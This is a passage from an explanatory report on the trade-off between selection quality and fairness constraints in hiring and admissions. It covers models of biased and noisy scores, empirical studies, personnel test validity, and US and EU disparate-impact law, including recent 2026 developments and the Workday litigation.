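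| 4 | 92 | 79, 76, 72, 60 | 379 | 46 |

Requiring at least one place for B does not lower the total, because the top five already include someone from B. Demographic parity requires two places for B and lowers the total by 1.2%. Each further place for B lowers the total by more than the last, because the employer gives up a better applicant from A for a weaker one from B.

The loss also depends on what the employer counts as quality. In the running example, the lists of 17 and 3, 15 and 5, and 12 and 8 can all be made up of qualified people. An employer that cares only whether its staff can do the job loses nothing by choosing any of them, but one that wants the best possible staff does lose something.

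### When the score marks one group down

Kleinberg and Raghavan then drop the assumption that scores are accurate. They model the Rooney Rule as one reserved place on a shortlist of k people:

- Group A has n applicants and group B has α times as many, where α is at most 1.
- Potential has the same distribution in both groups. The share of people with a potential of at least t is t^−(1+δ), where t starts at 1 and δ is a positive number.
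- The committee judges A's applicants correctly but divides the potential of everyone in B by β, a number greater than 1.

This distribution is a power law, in which a few people far outperform the rest, as with scientists' citation counts. If δ is 1, 25% of applicants have a potential of at least 2, and 1% have a potential of at least 10.

The rule changes the shortlist only when the committee would have chosen nobody from B. It then replaces the weakest finalist from A with the best applicant from B, who may be better or worse. Suppose the weakest finalist has a potential of 70, and the committee perceives each B applicant's potential as the true figure divided by 1.5. If B's best applicant seems to have a potential of 60, the true figure is 90, and the swap raises the shortlist's total potential by 20. If that applicant seems to have a potential of 40, the true figure is 60, and the swap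 lowers the total by 10.

For two finalists and a large pool, Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the reserved place raises expected quality exactly when φ is greater than 1, where

φ = α^(1/(1+δ)) × [1 − (1 + 1/c)^(−s) × (1 + s/(1 + c))] ÷ [s × (1 + c)^(−1−s)],

with s = δ/(1+δ) and c = α/β^(1+δ). When the rule changes the shortlist, φ is the average potential of the person it adds divided by that of the person it removes.

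With 60 applicants from A and 40 from B, α is 2/3. If δ is 1, the results for two finalists are:

| Committee's treatment of B | Chance that the added person is better | Average potential of the added person compared with the removed one |
|---|---|---|
| Divides potential by 1.5 | 40% | 19% lower |
| Divides potential by 2 | 51% | 5% lower |
| Divides potential by 3 | 58% | 12% higher |
| Ranks everyone in B below everyone in A | 64% | 63% higher |

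The rule helps only if β is above about 2.26, meaning that the committee credits B's applicants with less than 45% of their true potential. At a β of 2, the added person is slightly more likely than not to be better than the person removed, but the average still falls because the bad swaps lower it by more than the good ones raise it.

A longer shortlist makes the reserved place more useful, because the third-best applicant from A is easier to beat than the second-best. With three finalists and a β of 2, the added person has on average 14% more potential than the one removed.

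Whether the rule helps also depends on the size of B and the shape of the distribution. When the committee ranks everyone in B last and δ is 1, the rule helps if B has more than a quarter as many applicants as A. If potential has an upper limit, as on a test with a maximum mark, and the groups are equally large, the rule helps even when the bias is small, provided the pool is large enough. The best person in one group is, on average, better than the second-best in another group of the same size.

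All these results assume that the two groups have the same distribution of potential. If B's applicants are weaker on average, the reserved place helps less often.

### When the score is noisier for one group

A score can be right on average for both groups and still be less precise for one of them. Recruiters might, for instance, judge applicants from foreign schools less precisely than those from schools they know. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) models this difference by adding random error to each candidate's true quality, with larger errors in one group.

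Suppose quality has the same bell-shaped distribution in both groups. The score is exact for A, but for B it includes random error as large as the spread of quality itself. In a large pool that is 60% A and 40% B, selecting a fifth of the applicants gives these results for every 20 places:

| Method | Places for A | Places for B | Average true quality, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
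| One cut-off on the raw score | 10 | 10 | 1.20 |
| Demographic parity | 12 | 8 | 1.24 |
| Best estimate of each person's quality | 14 | 6 | 1.25 |

Ranking by the raw score favours B because random error gives some of its applicants very high scores. Parity raises quality by taking two places from B. Emelianov and colleagues prove that parity raises average quality in this model unless the selector takes exactly half the pool. If the selector takes more than half, ranking by the raw score favours the group with the more precise scores.

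A selector that knows how noisy the scores are can do better than parity. It estimates each person's quality as

mean + [variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)] × (score − mean).

For B the fraction is one half, so a score two standard deviations above the mean suggests a quality only one standard deviation above it. Few applicants from B therefore reach the top of the ranking. The college in Rastogi and Joachims's example selected this way, ranking applicants by their probability of being qualified. Compared with this method, parity gives B more places and lowers the quality of those selected.

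*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2021) bounds that loss. If the selector takes at most half the pool and average quality is not negative, selection under demographic parity achieves at least a fraction 1 − p of the best possible average quality, where p is the noisier group's share of the pool. In the example, the guaranteed minimum is 60% of the best possible average, and the actual figure is 99%.

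Parity is less certain to improve on a group-blind selector when the scores are also biased or the groups differ in average quality. It then lowers quality for some numbers of places. Parity can also lower quality when the selection is only a shortlist and an interview later reveals each person's true quality. It then helps if the shortlist is very long or barely longer than the number of jobs, but may hurt at lengths in between.

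### Telling the cases apart

The selector cannot tell from scores alone which of these models applies. A gap in average scores could come from a real difference, a mark-down or both, and a wider spread could come from varied ability or measurement error. The selector also needs to know how people with the same score in each group later performed.

| Performance at the same score | Likely explanation | Effect of moving places to B |
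|---|---|---|
| The same in both groups | The score is equally accurate | Lowers quality |
| Better in B at every score | The score marks B down | Can raise quality |
| Worse in B among high scorers, better among low scorers | The score is noisier for B | Lowers quality when places are few |

Few employers can fill in such a table, because they see only how the people they hired perform.

Past hiring is a poor substitute. Kleinberg and Raghavan show how to estimate β from the number of people hired from each group. If a committee hires one person a year for m years from pools of the same make-up, and N of those hired come from B, the best estimate satisfies

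β^(1+δ) = α × (m/N − 1).

Over 20 years with pools of 60 and 40, an unbiased committee would hire about eight people from B. If δ is 1, the estimate of β is 1.9 if the committee hired three people from B and 2.4 if it hired two. The break-even point for a two-person shortlist is 2.26, so a difference of one hire in 20 years changes whether the rule appears to help. The formula also assumes that the groups have equal potential, so it attributes the whole shortfall to bias.

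It is easier to establish whether the selector already uses group membership to interpret scores. Emelianov and colleagues advise policymakers to check this, because in their basic model parity has opposite effects on selectors that use it and those that don't.

### Equal recall in four public programmes

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, measured how much equal opportunity reduced the quality of selection in four programmes with too few places for everyone in need. They developed three of the case studies with government agencies and based the fourth on public data from DonorsChoose, a website where American teachers raise money for classroom projects.

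| Programme | Capacity | Outcome the model predicts | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people in four months | Return to jail within a year | White and non-white people |
| Housing inspections in San Jose, California | Some of 4,500 properties each year | Serious safety violation | Richer and poorer areas |
| Support for students in San Salvador | 10,000 of about 300,000 students | Dropping out | Students too old for their grade and others |
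| Help for DonorsChoose projects | 1,000 projects in two months | Failure to reach the funding goal | Poorer and richer schools |

The researchers trained models on past records and used a later period to work out how many places each group needed for recall, the true positive rate, to be equal across groups. They then gave each group that number of places in a still later period and selected its highest scorers. This tests the method as an agency would use it, without knowing future outcomes.

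Before the adjustment, all the models favoured one group. In Johnson County, recall was about 50% higher for white people than for non-white people, and the gap in San Salvador was as large as 250%. The adjustment reduced the gaps substantially. Precision changed by at most one percentage point in every programme, or five people on a list of 500, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

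A large change in who gets help can reduce precision this little when candidates near the cut-off have similar chances of needing it. Suppose an agency moves 50 of its 500 places from people with a 50% chance of needing help to people with a 40% chance. It reaches five fewer people in need, which lowers precision by one percentage point.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that a constraint is more likely to cause only a small loss of precision when a programme has few places, because many people just above and just below the cut-off are in need. They expect larger losses when a programme selects further down the list or predicts much less accurately for one group. But the constraint barely changed precision at any list length they tried in Johnson County, so their experiments do not confirm the effect of list length.

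*Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes the jail-outreach work in more detail and again reports that equalising recall did not reduce precision. It also finds that the risk score worked about equally well for each racial group near the top of the list, but less well for Black people further down. Equalising recall on a much longer list might therefore reduce precision. Because the paper comes from the same line of work, it supports the earlier result but does not independently replicate it.

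A more recent study, *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026), found the opposite. It compared several ways of choosing cut-offs when an agency can select at most 25% of people. Its own method did not require equal rates.

| Data | Recall with the study's own method | Recall with demographic parity | Share selected under parity | Recall with equalized odds | Recall with random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
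| Income in US census data | 70% | 18% | 17% | 26% | 25% |
| COMPAS | 41% | 8% | 8% | 25% | 25% |
| Diabetes | 44% | 1% | 1% | 24% | 25% |

The parity method left many places empty and did little better than chance with those it filled, but these results are evidence against the procedure for setting cut-offs, not against parity itself. Taking the top quarter of each group would satisfy parity and fill every place, and it would select better than a lottery as long as the score was informative within each group. The study's own method also had a drawback, since true positive rates differed between groups by 25 percentage points on the census data and 32 on COMPAS.

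### Engineering admissions in Chile

*Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection* (Mathioudakis, Castillo and colleagues, 2020) estimates how much demographic parity would lower the quality of selection at a sought-after engineering school in Chile. Its data include the test results and school grades of about 3,500 applicants from 2017, and the first-year university grades of about 3,000 students admitted between 2010 and 2014.

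The school ranked applicants by a weighted average of mathematics (45%), school grades (30%), natural sciences (15%) and language (10%). The researchers first found the weights that best predicted first-year grades. This raised the weight on school grades to 48% and on natural sciences to 27%, and lowered the weight on mathematics to 24% and on language to 2%. Even with these weights, the ranking favoured applicants from richer families and private schools, and to a lesser extent men.

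They then tried changing the weights again, adding bonus points for disadvantaged applicants, and reserving a share of places for them (a quota). Bonuses and quotas were equivalent, because for every bonus there is a quota that admits the same people. Either could almost eliminate the gap in selection rates with little loss in predicted first-year grades. Changing the weights worked less well for income and type of school.

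When the researchers put heavy weight on closing the gaps, the best bonuses were 30 points for applicants with below-median incomes, 35 for those from public schools and 9.4 for women. The top applicant had about 833 points and the last one admitted had between 722 and 733, so the two larger bonuses were substantial.

The loss is a prediction, because the school never tried these policies. Mathioudakis and colleagues assume that students with the same scores get the same grades on average, whatever their background, so a bonus can only lower predicted grades. The real loss would be smaller, and there might even be a gain, if the tests understate disadvantaged students' ability, but it would be larger if these students do worse than their scores suggest. The first-year grades could help test the assumption, but only for students admitted under the old policy.

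### Job tests: validity and diversity

Personnel psychologists have studied the same problem for decades and call it the validity–diversity trade-off. A measure's validity is its correlation with job performance, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (perfect prediction). In a widely cited 1998 summary, Schmidt and Hunter put the validity of cognitive ability tests at 0.51, among the highest of any measure. But white applicants score on average about 0.79 standard deviations higher than Black applicants on these tests, so employers seemed to have to choose between a more productive workforce and a more diverse one.

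A gap that size has a large effect when places are scarce. If 60% of applicants come from group A, 40% come from group B, and A scores 0.79 standard deviations higher on average, hiring the top fifth selects about 28% of A and 8% of B. This is close to the running example, where A gets 17 places and B gets 3.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that earlier researchers had overstated the validity of many measures, including cognitive tests. The error came from a correction for "range restriction". If an employer hires only people with high test scores, its staff have a narrow range of scores, so the correlation between scores and performance is weaker among staff than it would be among all applicants. Researchers correct for this by raising the estimate.

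The size of the correction for the narrower range of test scores among people hired came from studies that tested applicants before hiring, where the narrowing can be large. But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom the employer had almost never chosen by that test, so the narrowing was usually small. Applying the large correction to every study overstated how well the tests predict job performance. Without it, the estimated correlation between cognitive test scores and job performance falls to 0.31.

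*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), by the same researchers, adds a later analysis by Griebe and colleagues of 113 studies from this century, which puts the figure at 0.23. The 1998 estimate relied on studies that are now at least 50 years old, many of which covered manufacturing jobs. Performance in many current jobs depends more on teamwork, which may explain part of the fall.

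Some other measures now look better on both counts:

| Measure | Validity, 1998 | Validity, 2022 | White–Black gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

The revision greatly reduces the estimated loss from dropping cognitive tests. Removing the test from a combination of six measures lowered validity from 0.66 to 0.46 on the old figures, but lowers it only from 0.61 to 0.56 on the new ones. If scores follow a bell curve and an employer hires the top fifth of applicants, their expected performance exceeds the average applicant's by about 1.4 standard deviations multiplied by the validity. The expected loss in performance from removing the test therefore falls from 0.28 standard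 deviations to 0.07.

With the same two groups, hiring the top fifth by structured interview alone would select about 22.5% of A and 16% of B, a ratio of 0.72. *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* (2024) finds that leaving out cognitive tests usually has little or no effect on validity, but that reaching a ratio of 0.80 still requires some loss of validity.

Other psychologists dispute the lower estimates. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* defends range-restriction corrections for studies of existing employees, and Cucina and Hayes (2023) argue that a low validity for cognitive tests leads to several paradoxes. Sackett and colleagues accept that range restriction can matter in studies of existing employees. They calculate that it matters when the employer hired no more than about a tenth of applicants and used a method that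 correlates above 0.70 with the test, and they think few studies meet both conditions. If the critics are right, the loss from removing the test is more than 0.05, though not necessarily as much as 0.20.

Validity also varies widely around the average from one workplace to another. For structured interviews, it ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80% of settings. Cognitive tests remain the best available predictor of performance in training, according to Sackett and colleagues, though they note that nobody has yet rechecked those estimates for the same error. An employer that spends heavily on training new staff might therefore lose more by dropping the test than one that hires experienced people.

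### Why the estimates differ

The choice of method and model explains some of the variation. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* tested parity-type constraints on classifiers, which have no fixed number of places to fill. On one dataset, three models each reduced the gap in selection rates by about 96%, but one lost 16 percentage points of accuracy, another 15, and the third 1. Part of the loss came from a change in what the program was optimising rather than from parity itself.

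*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), a study of US tax audits, found a similar difference between methods for making the audit rate rise with income. Standard fairness methods sharply reduced audit revenue, whereas directly limiting the number of audits in each income group reduced it only modestly. In top-k selection, taking the best candidates from each group likewise avoids losses caused by an inefficient procedure.

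The trade-off also depends on the model an organisation starts with. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), which examines property tax assessments, notes that a trade-off between accuracy and fairness is inevitable in theory if the most accurate possible model makes different errors for different groups. But few organisations start with a model that accurate. The paper cites projects that improved both accuracy and fairness by collecting more data or correcting for bias in existing data.

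Studies also measure quality in different ways. Rodolfa and colleagues count everyone in need equally, so replacing one such person with another does not change the measured quality. Mathioudakis and colleagues use predicted grades, which reflect even small drops in quality. LinkedIn found that re-ranking barely changed the number of messages, but that number does not measure performance.

The quality measure can itself be biased. In the earlier example, the committee rated an applicant from B at 60 when their true potential was 90. If it shortlists that applicant in place of someone from A with 70, it records a loss of 10, although the shortlist's total true potential rises by 20. An employer that uses its own ranking score to measure a constraint's effect on quality can never find a gain, because the top k have the highest total score by definition.

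## Whether the law requires equal selection rates

Neither US nor European law generally requires an employer to select every group at the same rate. Both treat unequal rates as possible evidence of unlawful discrimination, which the employer may then have to justify. Under this doctrine, which US lawyers call disparate impact, a neutral practice is unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. Disparate treatment, a separate violation, means treating a person differently because of a protected trait.

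### From Griggs to the 1991 statute

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Supreme Court first applied it to disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high school diploma or a pass in a standardised test for its better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The lower courts had found that the company did not mean to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against it because neither requirement was significantly related to job performance. Employees hired before the diploma rule were doing the same work well without a diploma.

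In 1989 the Court made such cases harder to win in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, which concerned an Alaskan salmon cannery where most cannery workers were nonwhite and most other staff were white. The Court held that these figures alone proved nothing, and that the workers had to identify the particular practice that caused the imbalance. It also held that the workers, not the company, had to prove that the practice lacked a business justification.

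In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress reversed the second holding and wrote disparate impact into Title VII, but it kept the requirement that plaintiffs identify a specific practice.

### What each side has to prove

A claim under the 1991 statute has three steps:

1. The applicant must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
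3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt another practice that would meet its needs with less disparate impact.

A disparity alone therefore does not establish liability. It matters at the first step, and only if the applicant can connect it to a practice. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, warns in a letter explaining the statute that an employer who offers no justification will probably lose.

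In the running example, a rejected applicant from group B could point out that A got 17 places and B got 3, and identify the score as the cause. The employer would answer that the score identifies qualified applicants, since all 20 people it hired are qualified, whereas a score unrelated to the job would have picked about eight qualified people from this pool. The National Women's Law Center (2026) similarly gives a practice that predicts who will perform well as an example of a justification.

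A score that combines dozens of inputs makes the first step harder, because an outsider can rarely tell which input caused the gap. If the applicant shows that the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the statute lets the court treat the whole process as one practice.

The third step often depends on research into selection methods. An applicant rejected because of a cognitive test could propose structured interviews instead, which, on Sackett and colleagues' estimates, predict performance better and have a much smaller racial gap. The employer might reply that it cannot afford to interview all 100 applicants, and cost is a legitimate consideration. Another possible alternative is a better label, like the one that greatly reduced the care-programme algorithm's bias against Black patients. Reserving places by group is more doubtful, since it may itself be disparate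 treatment.

The statute does not use equal opportunity as its test either. The gap between the true positive rates in the score-only list may help an applicant argue that a better score exists. But the list is lawful if the employer proves that its score is job-related and if nobody can identify a suitable alternative.

Equal selection rates are not a complete defence. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a written test to decide who could be considered for promotion to supervisor. About 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with 80% of white candidates. The agency then promoted 22.9% of all the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that the Black candidates who had failed the test could still challenge it, because Title VII protects individuals and the test had excluded them from consideration. An employer using a ranked list therefore cannot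 necessarily defend a biased first screening by balancing the final selection.

### The four-fifths rule

The statute does not define how large a disparity must be. In 1978 four federal agencies, including the EEOC, adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain a rule of thumb. As the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) sets it out, the agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", the guidelines' term for disparate impact. The impact ratio is the ratio of selection rates described earlier, always with the highest group's rate as the divisor. In the running example, the rule gives these results:

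| Places for A | Places for B | Selection rates (A, B) | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 3 | 28.3%, 7.5% | 0.26 | Fails |
| 15 | 5 | 25%, 12.5% | 0.50 | Fails |
| 14 | 6 | 23.3%, 15% | 0.64 | Fails |
| 13 | 7 | 21.7%, 17.5% | 0.81 | Passes |
| 12 | 8 | 20%, 20% | 1.00 | Passes |
| 10 | 10 | 16.7%, 25% | 0.67 | Fails |

The rule is therefore weaker than demographic parity by one place out of 20. It protects whichever group has the lower selection rate, which is group A in the last row.

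The equal-opportunity list of 15 and 5 fails the four-fifths test by a wide margin. If everyone selected is qualified and the true positive rates are equal, the ratio of selection rates equals the ratio of base rates, which here is 25% ÷ 50%, or one-half. Such a list can pass only if the lower base rate is at least four-fifths of the higher one. An employer that gives qualified people from both groups the same chance of selection may therefore still have to justify its score.

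Failing the rule is evidence that the groups' results differ by enough to deserve attention, but not that the employer meant to discriminate, that the score is inaccurate or that a better method exists. *Avoiding Adverse Impact in Employment Practices*, from the human resources association SHRM, describes the rule as "not intended as a legal definition". Under the guidelines, a difference small enough to pass may still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer's conduct discouraged members of one group from applying. The second exception covers the employer whose advertising put off most of B's potential applicants and so brought the selection rates close together.

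Courts also use significance tests, which estimate how likely a gap would be if group membership had nothing to do with selection. The two methods often give opposite results. A lottery for the employer's 20 places would give B eight on average, with a standard deviation of just under 2. The score-only list, with three places for B, is about 2.5 standard deviations below that average, and courts have often treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as significant. The list with five places for B fails the four-fifths rule, but its gap is not statistically significant because it is only 1.5 standard deviations below the average.

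With a large pool, a gap in selection rates can pass the four-fifths rule and still be statistically significant. Suppose a company selects 20% of 10,000 men and 18% of 10,000 women. The ratio is 0.90, which passes, but the gap is about 3.6 standard deviations and is very unlikely to be chance. A court needs both the ratio, which measures the size of the gap, and the significance test, which measures how confident one can be that the gap is not an accident.

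### The federal government's change of position

In April 2025 President Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which directed the EEOC and other agencies to give disparate impact a lower priority in enforcement, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). In the order, Trump objected to what he called a "near insurmountable presumption" that unequal outcomes are unlawful. The Justice Department quoted that passage when it announced its next step.

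That step, on 9 June 2026, was a formal opinion from the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. It does not conclude that the 1991 statute is, provided that three limits apply:

| Issue | Under the 1978 guidelines | Under the opinion's limits |
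|---|---|---|
| Justification | The employer validates the practice, usually with a formal study | Tests, diplomas and background checks are presumptively job-related, and only a practice with no plausible link to the job fails |
| Cause | The employer examines its own process to find the source of a gap | The applicant must state facts at the start, and later prove, that the practice itself caused the gap |
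| Alternative | The employer looks for suitable alternatives when it validates the practice | The applicant must prove that an alternative has less impact and is equally effective, including on cost |

The first limit would make the largest difference. Suppose only 10 of the 20 people the employer selected by score were qualified, compared with an average of eight if it had used a lottery. An employer would struggle to validate such a weak score under the guidelines. But the score would probably be lawful under the opinion, because an employer need only show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose.

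The constitutional argument starts from the equal protection guarantee, which restricts racial classifications by government. The Office of Legal Counsel reasons that almost every hiring method has a disparate impact on some group. It argues that if employers can escape liability only through expensive proof, they will adjust their decisions by race until their selection rates seem unlikely to be challenged, and the government will have caused discrimination that it could not lawfully practise itself. The Office's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which a city discarded a promotion test because of the racial pattern of the results.

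The opinion therefore treats disparate impact as a way to detect hidden intent. Justice Antonin Scalia had suggested in *Ricci* that disparate impact might survive on that basis. The opinion takes its standard from *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination.

### Replies to the opinion

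The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reject this reading in an essay described in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that the doctrine does not demand racial proportionality, and that the opinion offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. They see no conflict with equal protection, and argue that the opinion ignores decades in which the Supreme Court interpreted and upheld the doctrine.

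Former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a similar rebuttal on 1 July. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), they point out that Title VII has always covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, which refers to effects. They add that no other justice joined Scalia's opinion in *Ricci*, and that *Callais* concerned the deliberate use of race in drawing electoral districts. They also worry that employers will feel free to use AI screening tools without checking that the tools measure anything relevant to the job.

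The running example supports part of each side's case. An employer with the score-only list could pass the four-fifths rule by moving four places to B, without learning whether its score is valid. The opinion describes this temptation, which is stronger if validating the score costs more than moving the places. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study that compares scores with later performance, 19 for a study of whether a test represents the actual work, and 25 for a study of whether it measures a trait important to the job.

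But the employer can also lawfully keep its list by proving that the score predicts performance. The opinion's claim that the guidelines impose liability for effects alone is hard to reconcile with its own long account of how employers can validate a practice. The stronger version of the argument is that this defence is too expensive to protect employers in practice. A few court cases are not enough to establish how often that expense drives employers to select by race.

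*Griggs* also weighs against the opinion, because the Supreme Court found liability there despite a finding of no discriminatory intent. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that the finding was doubtful, because Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. These facts might have led a court to suspect intent, but the Supreme Court based its decision on the consequences of Duke Power's requirements. Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute 20 years later without requiring proof of intent.

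### The guidelines and the remaining claims

The EEOC's *2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists ten planned changes, including withdrawal of the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, which include the four-fifths rule. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm, reports that the agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. A separate proposal, which must first go out for public comment, would end the duty to keep records for analysing selection by race, sex and ethnicity. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes the withdrawal as close, after the EEOC sent it to the White House for review. Agenda dates are only plans, and an entry on the agenda does not change the law.

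Other agencies moved faster. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed the guidelines from its hiring regulations but kept the requirement that federal selection methods be job-related. The change took effect on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. In October the EEOC rescinded its 2012 guidance on how employers should treat criminal records, effective immediately.

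None of this repeals the statute. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC, which asked for it, and Kim and Johnson add that courts do not have to give it special weight. A rejected applicant must still file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII, but can go to court even if the agency declines to act. States and cities can enforce their own laws, some of which are stricter. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) predicts that employers will use the opinion's arguments to defend against disparate-impact claims, so a court may eventually have to decide whether any of the three limits is correct.

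Withdrawing the guidelines could make some employers less secure legally. Ogletree Deakins points out that employers would still have to prove business necessity, but without official guidance on how to do it. Courts may still find the old validation methods persuasive, and an employer that has discarded its validation studies would not have that evidence to offer.

Title VII covers only employment, not school admissions. Title VI of the same 1964 act bans racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), however, private individuals have been unable to sue under it for disparate impact, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations. The constitutional guarantee of equal protection prohibits only purposeful discrimination. In New York's specialized high schools, the Black selection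 rate was about 0.17 times the rate for all other test-takers. That ratio is further from parity than the score-only list's, but the four-fifths rule does not apply to school admissions.

### Mobley v. Workday

Employers often buy their ranking software, which raises the question of whether the seller can also be liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its screening tools and been rejected every time.

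In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in northern California, allowed Mobley's disparate impact claims against Workday to proceed but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. She held that Workday was not an employment agency but could be liable as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the traditional task of rejecting applicants. A rejection that Mobley received at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied, helped support the inference that the screening was automated.

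In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary permission for the age claim to proceed as a collective action. The group could include people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and had been denied a recommendation. Workday objected that the group could be enormous, since employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. Lin replied that the group's size was no reason to refuse permission. The applicants shared the question of whether Workday's system for scoring, sorting, ranking or screening candidates had a disparate impact on older people.

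Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. The rulings matter for ranked selection because they mean a single supplier's ranking system can count as one practice even when thousands of employers use it. Otherwise, each applicant would have to build a separate statistical case against each employer, often from a handful of vacancies.

The Justice Department's opinion bears less directly on the collective action than on a race claim. Age discrimination comes under a separate statute, and the Office of Legal Counsel states that it does not address disparate impact under that statute, because age classifications do not face the same constitutional suspicion as racial ones. Employers also have an easier defence under the age statute, since they need to show only that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

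### Impact ratios in New York City

New York City requires employers to publish impact ratios for some automated hiring tools but sets no minimum ratio. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary with the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and combinations of the two. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.26 and still comply, although the figure might help an applicant start a claim under another law.

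For a tool that scores people, the published ratio can be a poor guide to who gets the jobs. The city's rules replace the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of everyone in the sample. Suppose the employer's 50 highest scorers include 32 people from A and 18 from B. The scoring rates are 53.3% and 45%, for an impact ratio of 0.84. But the employer hires only the top 20, where the ratio is 0.26. The published ratio would pass the four-fifths rule because it measures the top half of the list, while the disparity is concentrated in the top fifth. A ratio calculated at the actual cut-off would be more informative.

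Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The missing reports do not prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions, and employers themselves first judge whether their tools do so.

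### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

EU law has a similar doctrine called indirect discrimination. It applies when an apparently neutral rule or practice would put members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage compared with other people. The practice is lawful if it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. Once a claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none.

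In the EU, it is therefore mostly the employer who has to address alternatives, because it must show that its practice is necessary. This is difficult if an equally good method would disadvantage fewer people. In the US, the applicant has to identify a less discriminatory practice at the third step. The EU standard differs even more from the Justice Department's reading, which treats "necessity" as little more than usefulness.

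*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, examines how European courts decide whether a disadvantage is large enough, and finds no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare, which kind of disadvantage matters and how large the gap must be, and they do not always require statistics. A programmer therefore cannot write the test into software as a fixed threshold.

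One leading case, *Seymour-Smith* (1999), concerned a British rule that employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition. The ratio is 0.89, above four-fifths, but 31.1% of women fell short compared with 22.6% of men, so women were 38% more likely to be excluded. The European Court of Justice thought these figures did not appear to show a considerable difference. It added that a smaller gap might be enough if it persisted over a long period, which a ratio for a single year cannot show.

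Wachter and colleagues do not want to replace the judge with a formula, but they think courts need consistent statistics. They propose conditional demographic disparity, which compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people selected, among candidates who are alike on some legitimate factor. It can be written as a difference:

disparity = group's share of those rejected − group's share of those selected.

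Without any such factor, B makes up 46.3% of the people rejected in the score-only list (37 of 80) and 15% of those selected (3 of 20), a disparity of 31.3 percentage points. The earlier list that took equal shares of experienced and inexperienced applicants gave B seven places. Its overall disparity is 6.3 points, but within each level of experience it is zero:

| Applicants | B's share of those rejected | B's share of those selected | Disparity |
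|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 14/42 = 33.3% | 6/18 = 33.3% | 0 |
| Inexperienced | 19/38 = 50% | 1/2 = 50% | 0 |
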